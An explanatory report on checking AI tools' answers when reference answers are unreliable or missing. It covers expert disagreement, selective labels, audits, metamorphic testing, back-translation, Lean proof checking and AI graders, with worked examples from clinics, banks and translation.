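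Experts who rate free text may also disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute practice session, each psychiatrist rated every response on eight aspects, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm, using a five-point scale with written descriptions. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists differed most over responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where an error could do great harm.

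The lowest figure was for whether the chatbot made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on this. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such ratings matches nobody's clinical judgement.

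The ICC may overstate the disagreement. It falls when the responses are of similar quality, and the ratings deviated by only about half a point on average. Three people also can't represent a whole profession. However, a larger group didn't agree much more. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were, with an ICC of 0.31.

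A more detailed form seems to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each rated the same 90 simulated conversations, which involved different levels of suicide risk. They used a form with 30 defined items, trained beforehand, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. All three worked for Spring Health, the company behind the form, so outside clinicians might agree less. But they also recorded more specific observations, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists' dispute could become one item on such a form, covering whether the response states that it comes from an AI. Raters would probably agree on that, although somebody would still have to decide whether a good response needs the reminder. Caban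 also points out that raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

An operator can check the quality of expert answers without understanding them. For example, a manager whose tool reads medical images can send a random sample of them to a second radiologist, who sees neither the first radiologist's answers nor the tool's, and count the disagreements. The manager should compare the answers case by case, because averages can hide changes. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed data from five readers who marked cell nuclei with and without an algorithm's suggestions. Overall, the readers agreed with a separate AI system about 55% of the time under both conditions, but in about one in five of the paired answers, a reader agreed with that system under only one condition.

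### Outcomes that arrive later

An operator can check a tool's answers against what later happened instead of against an expert's opinion. For example, a bank employee can see whether a borrower repaid without being an expert in credit risk. But the bank may have to wait years, and many cases never produce an outcome.

Earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses as "selective labels". A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives 2012 figures for LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to a loan, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted. The other 337,277 applications, or 86%, have no repayment outcome. A credit-scoring tool could do well on the approved applicants and badly on everyone else.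 Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this, because LendingClub issued no loans on the 180,903 applications with a recorded score below 660, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid.

Medical outcomes can be observed selectively in the same way. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed. At the X-ray clinic, the tool itself affects which outcomes are observed when it marks images for follow-up.

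Sometimes every case has an answer, but some answers are much more reliable than others. In the evaluation described in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, tissue samples confirmed the cancers, but a case counted as benign if two radiologists agreed that it was. The radiologists could consult records of biopsies from the 12 months after each mammogram, which would have revealed some cancers they had overlooked. But if a cancer stayed hidden for longer and the tool also missed it, the evaluation counted the tool's answer as correct.

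The remedy is to get the best available answers for a random sample of cases. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that this gives valid but less precise estimates, as long as the researcher controls each case's chance of being sampled. The clinic does this when a radiologist reads random images from the unmarked archive. A bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject, and accept the losses.

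### Cases with known answers

Testers can also build cases themselves, so they know the answers in advance. Högberg and colleagues mention researchers who inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test both software and people. An operator can use such cases to test a tool or the experts who supply the reference answers.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested the experts they had recruited to supply reference answers for claims in long research reports written by AI systems. Each expert had PhD-level knowledge and had published peer-reviewed research as first author in the relevant field. Each proposed six research questions, received an AI-written report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They then had to decide whether the scientific literature supported each of a selection of claims.

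A quarter of the claims were hidden test items. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a qualification. This took little subject knowledge, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden items correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

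The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden items correctly, but this does not mean that they get 40% of ordinary claims wrong. The hidden items included 120 with a planted error, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have misjudged at least 33 of those 120. A specialist who trusts too easily would probably score better on the other claims in the test set, because only 27% of them were unsupported. But such a specialist is a poor source of reference answers for a tool that makes errors.

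The researchers then had the specialists review disagreements between the reference answers and an AI system. The AI system checked the same claims and had to supply evidence whenever it disagreed with the current reference answer. A specialist compared the evidence on both sides and changed the reference answer only if the AI system had the stronger case. There were three of these audits, each using a stronger AI system than the one before. Accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% on the specialists' first attempt to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%. In the first audit, the specialists corrected 32 of their errors after seeing a correct AI verdict. When the AI verdict was wrong, they kept 19 correct answers and gave up only four. They were evidently much better at weighing evidence they were given than at finding it all themselves.

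All 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, about 25 minutes each. On the test set, the first round took about two thirds of the experts' time and the three audits took the rest. An operator who has already paid for one round of expert answers might therefore get more from auditing the disputed answers than from a second full round.

An audit of disputed answers misses cases where the AI system and the reference answer are both wrong in the same way. After the first audit, 16 of the 143 hidden items were still wrong for this reason. The method also favours the tool under test if the disputes come from that tool, because its score can only go up. Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements between their own checking system and SciFact, a public collection of scientific claims, and the system's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Much of that gain may be real, but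 nobody looked for errors among the agreements. A clinic manager can avoid this bias by sending the radiologist all the disputed images mixed with a random sample of undisputed ones, without saying which are which.

### How faulty reference answers distort a score

Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right with probability a, while the reference answer is right with probability r. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

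observed agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If a tool is 95% accurate and the reference answers are 90% accurate, the tool's measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, or 86%. Even a perfect tool would score only 90%.

A tester who knows r can reverse the calculation:

a = (observed agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

The estimate of the tool's accuracy depends heavily on r, the accuracy of the reference answers. If the tool agrees with 86% of the reference answers, its true accuracy is 95% when r is 90%, but only 87.5% when r is 98%. Two equally accurate experts with independent errors agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so if they agree on 82% of cases, r is about 90%. The manager can do this arithmetic alone, but the result is only a rough guide because experts with similar training tend to make similar errors.

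Errors in the reference answers are more dangerous when the tool shares them, because they raise its score. If 90% of the reference answers are correct, a tool that matches them all, including the errors, would score 100%. In a comparison of two suppliers, it would beat a 95% accurate tool that scored 86% against the same answers. This can happen when a developer trains a tool on answers from the same source that the tester uses.

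Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) looked for this effect in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI assistant trained on labels from the same public collection as the images. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the assistant to 65.3% with it. The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiologists in training to grade the images again. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call. Of the 25 that the collection had labelled healthy, the panel considered five diseased. On the 27 clear images, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the assistant, a difference that chance could explain.

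The panel's answers are not clearly better than the original ones. Its members often disagreed before they met, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.38 on whether an image showed disease. With 27 images instead of 50, the researchers were also less likely to detect a real benefit. Still, the study shows that changing the reference answers can turn a clear benefit into a doubtful one, with the same students, images and software.

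When a condition is rare, false positives in the reference answers distort test results the most. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 cases, 10% of which had the condition. The reference answers correctly marked those 1,000 as positive, but also wrongly marked 10% of the other 9,000. A perfect tool flags only the 1,000 true positives, but the reference answers contain 1,900 positives, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 53%.

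The X-ray clinic could run into this problem with its sample of 500 images. Suppose the radiologist finds all ten nodules but also mistakes a harmless shadow for a nodule in 1% of the other 490 images, which adds about five. A perfect tool would flag only ten of the 15 images the radiologist called positive, so the manager would record a sensitivity of 67%. A second radiologist could remove most of this distortion by checking only those 15 images, though this would not reveal nodules that the first radiologist missed.

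### Five tools at one hospital

The most detailed account of people struggling with reference answers is about subject experts. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital. They observed 31 meetings about AI tools, conducted 22 interviews, and followed 23 managers who were deciding which tools to adopt. The managers were themselves radiologists, and most still read images daily or weekly.

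The managers chose five tools with high published accuracy and tried each one on the hospital's own cases, with colleagues supplying the reference answers:

| Tool's task | Published result | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | Match with experts' outlines of 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
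| Estimate a child's bone age | Accuracy of 0.989 for a match within 12 months | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
| Find cancer on mammograms | AUC of 0.93, which is 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
| Sort chest X-rays by urgency | AUC of 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 diseases | Four radiologists | Two senior radiologists in agreement |
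| Classify breast lumps on ultrasound | AUC of 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsies, or a diagnosis after one year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some cases, one radiologist for most |

All five tools were disappointing. When the managers projected the brain tumour tool's outlines on a screen, they saw that it had included part of the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour. The bone age tool's estimates often differed from those of the hospital's radiologists, and at first nobody knew why.

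The managers compared how the tools and their colleagues reached an answer. The ultrasound tool judged a lump from two cropped images, without clinical information that the radiologists considered very important. A radiologist in ordinary practice would be committing malpractice by ignoring a patient's earlier mammograms, but the radiologists in the mammogram tool's study read each image without them so that they and the tool had the same information.

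Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what" and "know-how". Know-what is the recorded answer, such as "malignant". Know-how is the practice a radiologist uses to reach an answer safe enough to act on, which may include looking at old images, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. Developers train and score their tools on the recorded answers, so a tool can match those answers well and still do badly on cases where a radiologist would have looked further before deciding.

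The managers then started to doubt their own reference answers. Neuroradiologists had several accepted ways to outline a tumour, and each gave a different result. One manager said of the bone age answers, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." For the chest X-ray tool, the managers had relabelled an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal because they did not want the tool to move those patients up the queue.

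Even an excellent tool can score poorly against weak reference answers, so the disappointing pilots don't prove that the tools were bad. For the mammogram tool, the hospital mostly used one radiologist's opinion, a weaker reference than the biopsies the developers had used. To tell whether the tool or the reference answers are at fault, researchers can have one expert re-diagnose cases from every site. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system*, a study plan for a prostate biopsy tool, uses a lead pathologist for this. If the tool's results still vary between hospitals when one person provides all the reference answers, different standards among pathologists can't be the cause.

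Three of the five tools moved forward anyway. The managers accepted occasional errors from the chest X-ray tool because it only set the order in which radiologists read the images. They kept the brain tumour and bone age tools because their existing methods were also unreliable. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear because the managers could not tell whether the benefits would justify the risks. This evidence comes from one hospital, and its tools are now seven years old, but the problems with the reference answers did not depend on the software. The managers needed their medical training to find those problems. A clinic manager without that training would not have known whether the same poor scores were due to the tool's errors or the radiologist's.

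### Disputed and settled answers

Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that people construct every set of reference answers by deciding which cases to include, which categories to use and whose judgement counts, and that other decisions would produce other answers. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached an accuracy of 74%. When they merged the types into five and trained a new model, it reached 92%. Which set of categories is correct depends on what the map is for. In another example, the makers of a well-known mushroom dataset put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. The dataset shows only "edible" and "poisonous", so people who use it today can't tell which labels were guesses.

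Some reference answers are more certain than others. Once a bank has chosen how many missed payments count as a default, whether a borrower defaulted is a matter of fact. The city official's English letter gives a deadline of 12 March, and the Spanish version either gives the same date or does not. Högberg and colleagues point out that even direct measurements depend on choices about what to measure and how, but that doesn't make all reference answers equally uncertain. An operator needs to know how often another qualified person, following the same definition, would give a different answer.

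The reliability of experts' answers can vary greatly within one field. The oncology newspaper The ASCO Post reported an estimate that a panel of experts would confirm 97.7% of US pathologists' breast biopsy diagnoses of invasive cancer, but only about 38% of their diagnoses of atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer. For some newer categories, experts have not yet agreed on a standard. Friends of Cancer Research, a US advocacy organisation, notes that none is universally accepted for breast cancers with low levels of HER2, a protein that certain cancer drugs target. A tool's accuracy on invasive cancer is therefore much better evidence of its reliability than its accuracy on atypia or low HER2, even if the same pathologists supplied all the reference answers.

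An operator can score the tool without the disputed cases, then with all of them counted as healthy, and then with all of them counted as diseased, as Baltay and colleagues did with their 23 uncertain X-rays. Suppose the clinic's radiologists agree on ten nodules but disagree on four other spots, and the tool flags nine of the ten and one of the four. Its sensitivity is 90% if the manager leaves out the disputed spots or counts them as harmless, and 71% if the manager counts them as nodules. The radiologists may never agree on what the four spots are, but the clinic uses the tool for referrals, and the radiologists can probably say whether they would want those patients referred.

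## Checks that need no right answers

Reference answers take expert time, which a small clinic may not be able to afford. Software testers have long faced a similar problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if nobody knows the correct output or if working it out would take too much effort. One example is a program that computes a number nobody has computed before. Testers call any means of checking whether an output is right an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

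*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps a tester decide whether a program passed. Such a tool can pass a program that did something wrong (a miss) or fail one that worked properly (a false alarm). An operator without reference answers can still use such an oracle if she knows which mistakes it tends to make.

### Metamorphic testing

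In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, in which a tester runs a program on an input and on a changed version of it, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates this with squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so if a program gives different results for the two, the tester can tell it has a fault without knowing either square. Meta, NASA and Google have used the method.

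Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule behind such a test as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the tool, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the changed one. Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, such as having the same meaning. Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs, such as giving the same answer. The tool fails the test if Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It first answered that there was no clear connection, but after a paraphrase it said that the sentence did follow. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still see that at least one answer must be wrong.

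The simplest test is to repeat a case. A clinic manager, for example, can upload 200 images again under new patient numbers and see whether any marks appear or disappear.

For tools that read text, the operator can also reword the input. If a clinic uses a chatbot to sort patients' messages by urgency, "my chest hurts when I climb stairs" and "climbing stairs makes my chest hurt" should get the same rating.

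An operator can also change an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name in an image file or the street name in a letter. The city official can have the tool translate both versions of the letter, then compare the Spanish texts with her word processor. If anything besides the street name differs, she can ask a Spanish speaker about that passage, since both wordings may be fine. She can also make a change that matters, such as moving a deadline from 12 March to 19 March, and check that the Spanish date changes too.

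Repeating a case requires no subject knowledge, but the other tests may, because somebody has to know that the changed detail is irrelevant. If the official changes "Dear Mr Lopez" to "Dear Ms Lopez", a correct translation changes "Estimado" to "Estimada", and other words in the letter may also change. Someone who knows no Spanish might report this as a fault. Similarly, a manager who mirrors a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, and a doctor may consider "chest pain" and "chest tightness" different symptoms. An expert can approve a list of changes once, and the operator can then apply them to as many cases as she likes. She can pick the cases at random, one of the methods listed in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

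Cho and colleagues collected 191 such rules from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging whether a text was positive or negative. On average, the models broke the rule in 18% of tests. They did so in 10% of tests that repeated the input unchanged, 11% of those that added an unrelated sentence, and 17% of those that paraphrased the text, though the mix of tasks differed somewhat. An operator should start with plain repeats, because if a tool changes its answer in 10% of repeats and 11% of cases with an extra sentence, the sentence probably isn't the main cause of the changes.

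The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, most often because the change had altered the meaning of the input or had not altered it enough. For example, a program that inserted typing errors turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. An operator who makes a few dozen changes by hand can avoid most such mistakes.

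All three models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably break fewer rules. But the triage models in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) still changed their advice when the wording differed in medically irrelevant ways, so the tests remain worth running. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten rules that suit the system. An organisation with a programmer can use *LLMORPH* (2026), which automatically runs the tests on a language model and lists the pairs that failed.

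### Back-translation and question tables

The official's main problem, checking whether the Spanish letter means the same as the English one, is harder. Recipients may be no better able to judge. Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, quote a Mandarin-speaking parent on Google Translate: "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not."

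Many people who can't read a translation check it with back-translation. An official who has translated an English letter into Spanish, for example, has a translation tool turn the Spanish back into English and compares the two English texts. This is a kind of metamorphic test, in which the meaning should survive the round trip. It can reveal serious errors. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru et al., 2022) describes a case in which Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine until speaking to the doctor into Chinese for "keep taking" it. An accurate back-translation would have shown the doctor an instruction to keep taking the medicine.

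However, the second translation can introduce new errors or hide errors in the first. Suppose the official writes "Your hearing is on 12 March" and the tool uses "audición", which means the sense of hearing or an audition, instead of "audiencia", a court hearing. The second translation may turn "audición" back into "hearing", and the official would see exactly the sentence she wrote.

A question table makes the comparison easier. A language model writes questions about the English original and answers them from that text. It then answers the same questions from the back-translation, and the user compares the answers. Suppose the official's letter also says "You must bring the original lease", but the Spanish version makes this optional. The table might look like this:

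| Question | Answer from the English letter | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| When is the hearing? | 12 March | 12 March |
| What must the recipient bring? | The original lease | Nothing |

The table can still miss errors that the back-translation hides, such as "audición", and errors in anything the questions leave out. The official can reduce the second risk by writing some of the questions herself, based on her list of unacceptable errors.

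### How well people judge translations with these aids

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested both methods on people in much the same position as the official. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Five bilingual people had already judged the translations, and the researchers had chosen ten that were safe and ten that needed review.

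The participants made each decision first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish text, and another read a short assessment by a language model. A third received a back-translation, and the fourth received a question table.

| Feedback | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Good translations recognised after | Bad translations recognised after |
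|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Language model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Every aid except error highlights led to a statistically significant improvement. The highlights marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read, and one participant thought they would help only people who already knew Spanish.

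The group with question tables made the most correct decisions, but it also started with the highest accuracy. Back-translation raised accuracy slightly more (11.3 percentage points against 10.6), and the two groups' final results did not differ significantly. Participants who read the language model's assessment changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for question tables. Ki and colleagues favour aids that let people compare the texts themselves over aids that give them a verdict.

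Participants recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. Without help, they accepted 73.3% of the good translations but rejected only 50.9% of the bad ones, about the rate expected by chance. Even with a question table, they would have shared almost a third of the bad translations.

The researchers made the bad translations by planting errors in human ones, mostly by changing or leaving out important information. Real translation errors may be easier or harder to notice. Each group also had only about 18 people, so the ranking of the two best methods could easily change in a larger study.

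An earlier experiment was less favourable to back-translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote requests for web forms, such as a question to a hotel, and sent them in Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English until they were happy with the result. Across 2,486 completed requests, back-translation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers did not rate the translations significantly better.

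Participants in the study by Ki and colleagues could reject a bad translation, while those in the earlier study had to improve it by changing the English, which had unpredictable effects. One participant replaced "English" with "English language", which stopped the Czech version from calling the writer's son an Englishman. Another replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" and got a worse translation. The translations also averaged 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality, which left little room for improvement.

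However, the correlation between participants' confidence and the quality of their translations was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The official can therefore use a back-translation to look for specific differences, but feeling reassured by it is very weak evidence that the letter is correct.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied a higher-stakes case in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from an emergency department's discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate. Then 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a back-translation or an automatic quality rating.

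The main measure added points for correct decisions and subtracted points for wrong ones, with larger gains and losses when the physician was confident. Back-translation hardly changed the average score (7.9 to 8.6), while the quality rating raised it from 11.2 to 19.6. But back-translation was much better at revealing dangerous errors. For a sentence about two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a quality rating. For a sentence about draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The quality rating was better at helping physicians accept good translations.

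These physicians' medical knowledge probably helped them see which differences in the English mattered. Back-translation can partly make up for not knowing Chinese, but the user still has to know what the message must convey. The official knows this for her own letters, but might not for a letter from the health department.

Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 2% of Google's Spanish translations of sentences from such instructions posed a risk of significant harm. If the official's letters had the same rate, 1,000 sentences would include about 20 bad translations. If she did as well as the participants with question tables, she would hold back about 14 of the bad translations and about 149 of the good ones. A bilingual colleague would then have to read about 163 sentences instead of 1,000, but about six bad translations would still go out.

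The official could also ask a few recipients to write down the deadline and the amount they think they owe. She can read the numbers without knowing Spanish, and this check doesn't depend on a second machine translation. Clinicians told Deng and colleagues that they often use a similar technique called teach-back, in which they ask patients to repeat the treatment plan in their own words.

### Machine-checked proof

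In mathematics, software can replace much more of the expert's work. People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as code in the programming language Lean, and a checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. For example, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and that a separate checker verifies every step.

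People can use such a checker to verify mathematics they don't fully understand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof he still had small doubts about. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides on Lean, the team that verified the proof did so "without fully understanding it". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes another large project, in which software engineers volunteered to complete pieces of a proof at weekends.

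In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three of the manuscripts that had no Lean code because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for people who want to interpret such code, explains that a reader first has to ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one the author intended.

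Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A short piece of Lean code appears to state this for all natural numbers. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the code as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

Other slips are more dangerous because they make a theorem easier to prove. Suppose the code required the numbers to be positive but also accidentally required a and b to be equal. The statement would then be true and much easier to prove than Fermat's Last Theorem. The checker would accept a correct proof of this statement, and someone who looked only at the result could believe that Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved.

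The code can also prove a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena has no reason to think that the remaining checks would fail. Still, a manager who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could not tell what the checker had verified.

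Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. A mathematician who knows Lean can often do it easily, but sometimes it is a large task. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated ones.

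Running the checker takes no mathematical knowledge, though it may take a powerful computer. Xena reports having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Few operators can use a check as strong as this, because nobody can define a lung nodule or a good translation precisely enough in code. But some everyday tools produce answers that software can partly check. Terragni notes that computer code either compiles or doesn't, and either passes its tests or fails. If a clinic uses AI to plan shifts, a spreadsheet can check that no nurse is assigned to two places at once. The manager still has to make sure the list of rules is complete. If nobody wrote down that every night shift needs a qualified nurse, a schedule without one could pass.

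### What a failed or passed check proves

If the X-ray tool marks an image on the first upload but not on the second, one of the two answers must be wrong. The manager can't tell which, but can calculate a minimum error rate. If 20 of 200 images get different answers, at least 20 of the 400 answers, or 5%, are wrong. In general, if a tool gives different yes-or-no answers in a share d of pairs, at least d/2 of all its answers are wrong. This holds only if both inputs have the same correct answer, which is certain when the manager uploads the same image twice. If the manager changes a detail between uploads, it holds only if that detail doesn't affect the correct answer.

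Passing a check does not limit how often the tool can be wrong. Even if all 200 pairs agree, the tool could be wrong every time. A tool that never marks anything would pass every repeat test while missing every nodule. A translation tool that always writes "audición" for a court hearing can pass when the official repeats the letter, changes the street name or makes a question table. A second AI system could make the same mistake. A machine-checked proof is stronger because a pass does establish the formal statement, but the checker will still accept the proof if that statement misrepresents what was meant.

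Cho and colleagues could measure how often wrong answers pass metamorphic tests because their test questions came with reference answers. In about 27% of their tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed. In another 10% or so, the answer was wrong and the test failed, so the tests missed almost three quarters of the wrong answers. Each test used only one rule. An operator who applies several rules to the same case would catch more errors, but no number of rules would catch an error that the tool makes consistently.

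Stable answers were not much more likely to be right, either. For questions about a passage, about a quarter of the original answers were wrong whether the test passed or failed. When a test failed, the error was often in the answer to the changed question, or there was no real error. These figures combine many kinds of changes, including deliberately garbled text, so simply repeating a question might be more informative. Still, if the tool gives the manager the same answer about an image twice, that answer could be wrong.

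These checks are most useful before an expensive test. If the X-ray tool changes its answer on 20 of 200 images when they are uploaded a second time, the manager can demand an explanation from the supplier before paying a radiologist to read any of them. If no answers change, the clinic still needs the radiologist, because the tool may have missed the same nodule both times.

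## Using other AI systems as graders

An AI grader is an AI system that scores another system's answers (researchers usually call it an "LLM judge"). It may catch errors that a tool makes every time, and it costs far less than an expert. Developers of language models use such graders widely, but an operator who uses one has to check whether its scores are right, which can again require an expert.

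### How a grader works

For each answer, the operator sends the grader the question, the tool's answer, a scoring guide and, optionally, a reference answer. The grader returns a score, often with a short explanation. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini receives a task, a reference solution and one system's solution, but not that system's name. It scores the solution on ten aspects, such as whether the result is correct and whether all the legal issues are covered. The scores convert to a total out of 100, and 50 is a pass.

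One grader may be unusually strict or lenient, so testers often combine several into a panel. They take the majority for yes-or-no verdicts and the mean or median for points. *GPBam* (2026), another test based on German law, uses three graders from three developers and takes the median. If the graders gave 4, 11 and 12 points, the median would be 11, while the mean would be 9.

*GPBam* also has the graders mark three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. An operator can copy this check without knowing any law. If a grader gives a good mark to the solution to a different case, its marks can't be trusted.

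### Marking questions the grader gets wrong

A grader that cannot answer a question itself may approve a wrong answer that sounds convincing. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how often graders agree with experts on questions the graders cannot answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, such as how to account for leased telephones. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each answer three times. After the researchers removed the 14% of answers without a clear human verdict, five of the models marked the rest.

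This table shows how well two of the graders agreed with the human marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Reference answer supplied | GPT-4o, questions it got right | GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | Llama 3.3, questions it got right | Llama 3.3, questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| The grader's own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
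| A human expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Without an expert's answer, both graders did little better than chance on the questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. The margins of error are wide, up to 0.14 either way, but the expert's answer made a large difference for all five graders. Even a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, graded better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one.

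The reference answer has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the existing benchmark were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. When they used deliberately wrong references on the questions GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the human marks fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference.

An expert doesn't have to write the reference answers, though. On the same questions, agreement was 0.61 when GPT-4o wrote the answers and people confirmed them, and 0.69 when people wrote them, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing and checking a finance question and its answer took about an hour, and confirming an existing answer is probably quicker. The specialists in *DeepFact* were likewise better at weighing evidence than at finding it.

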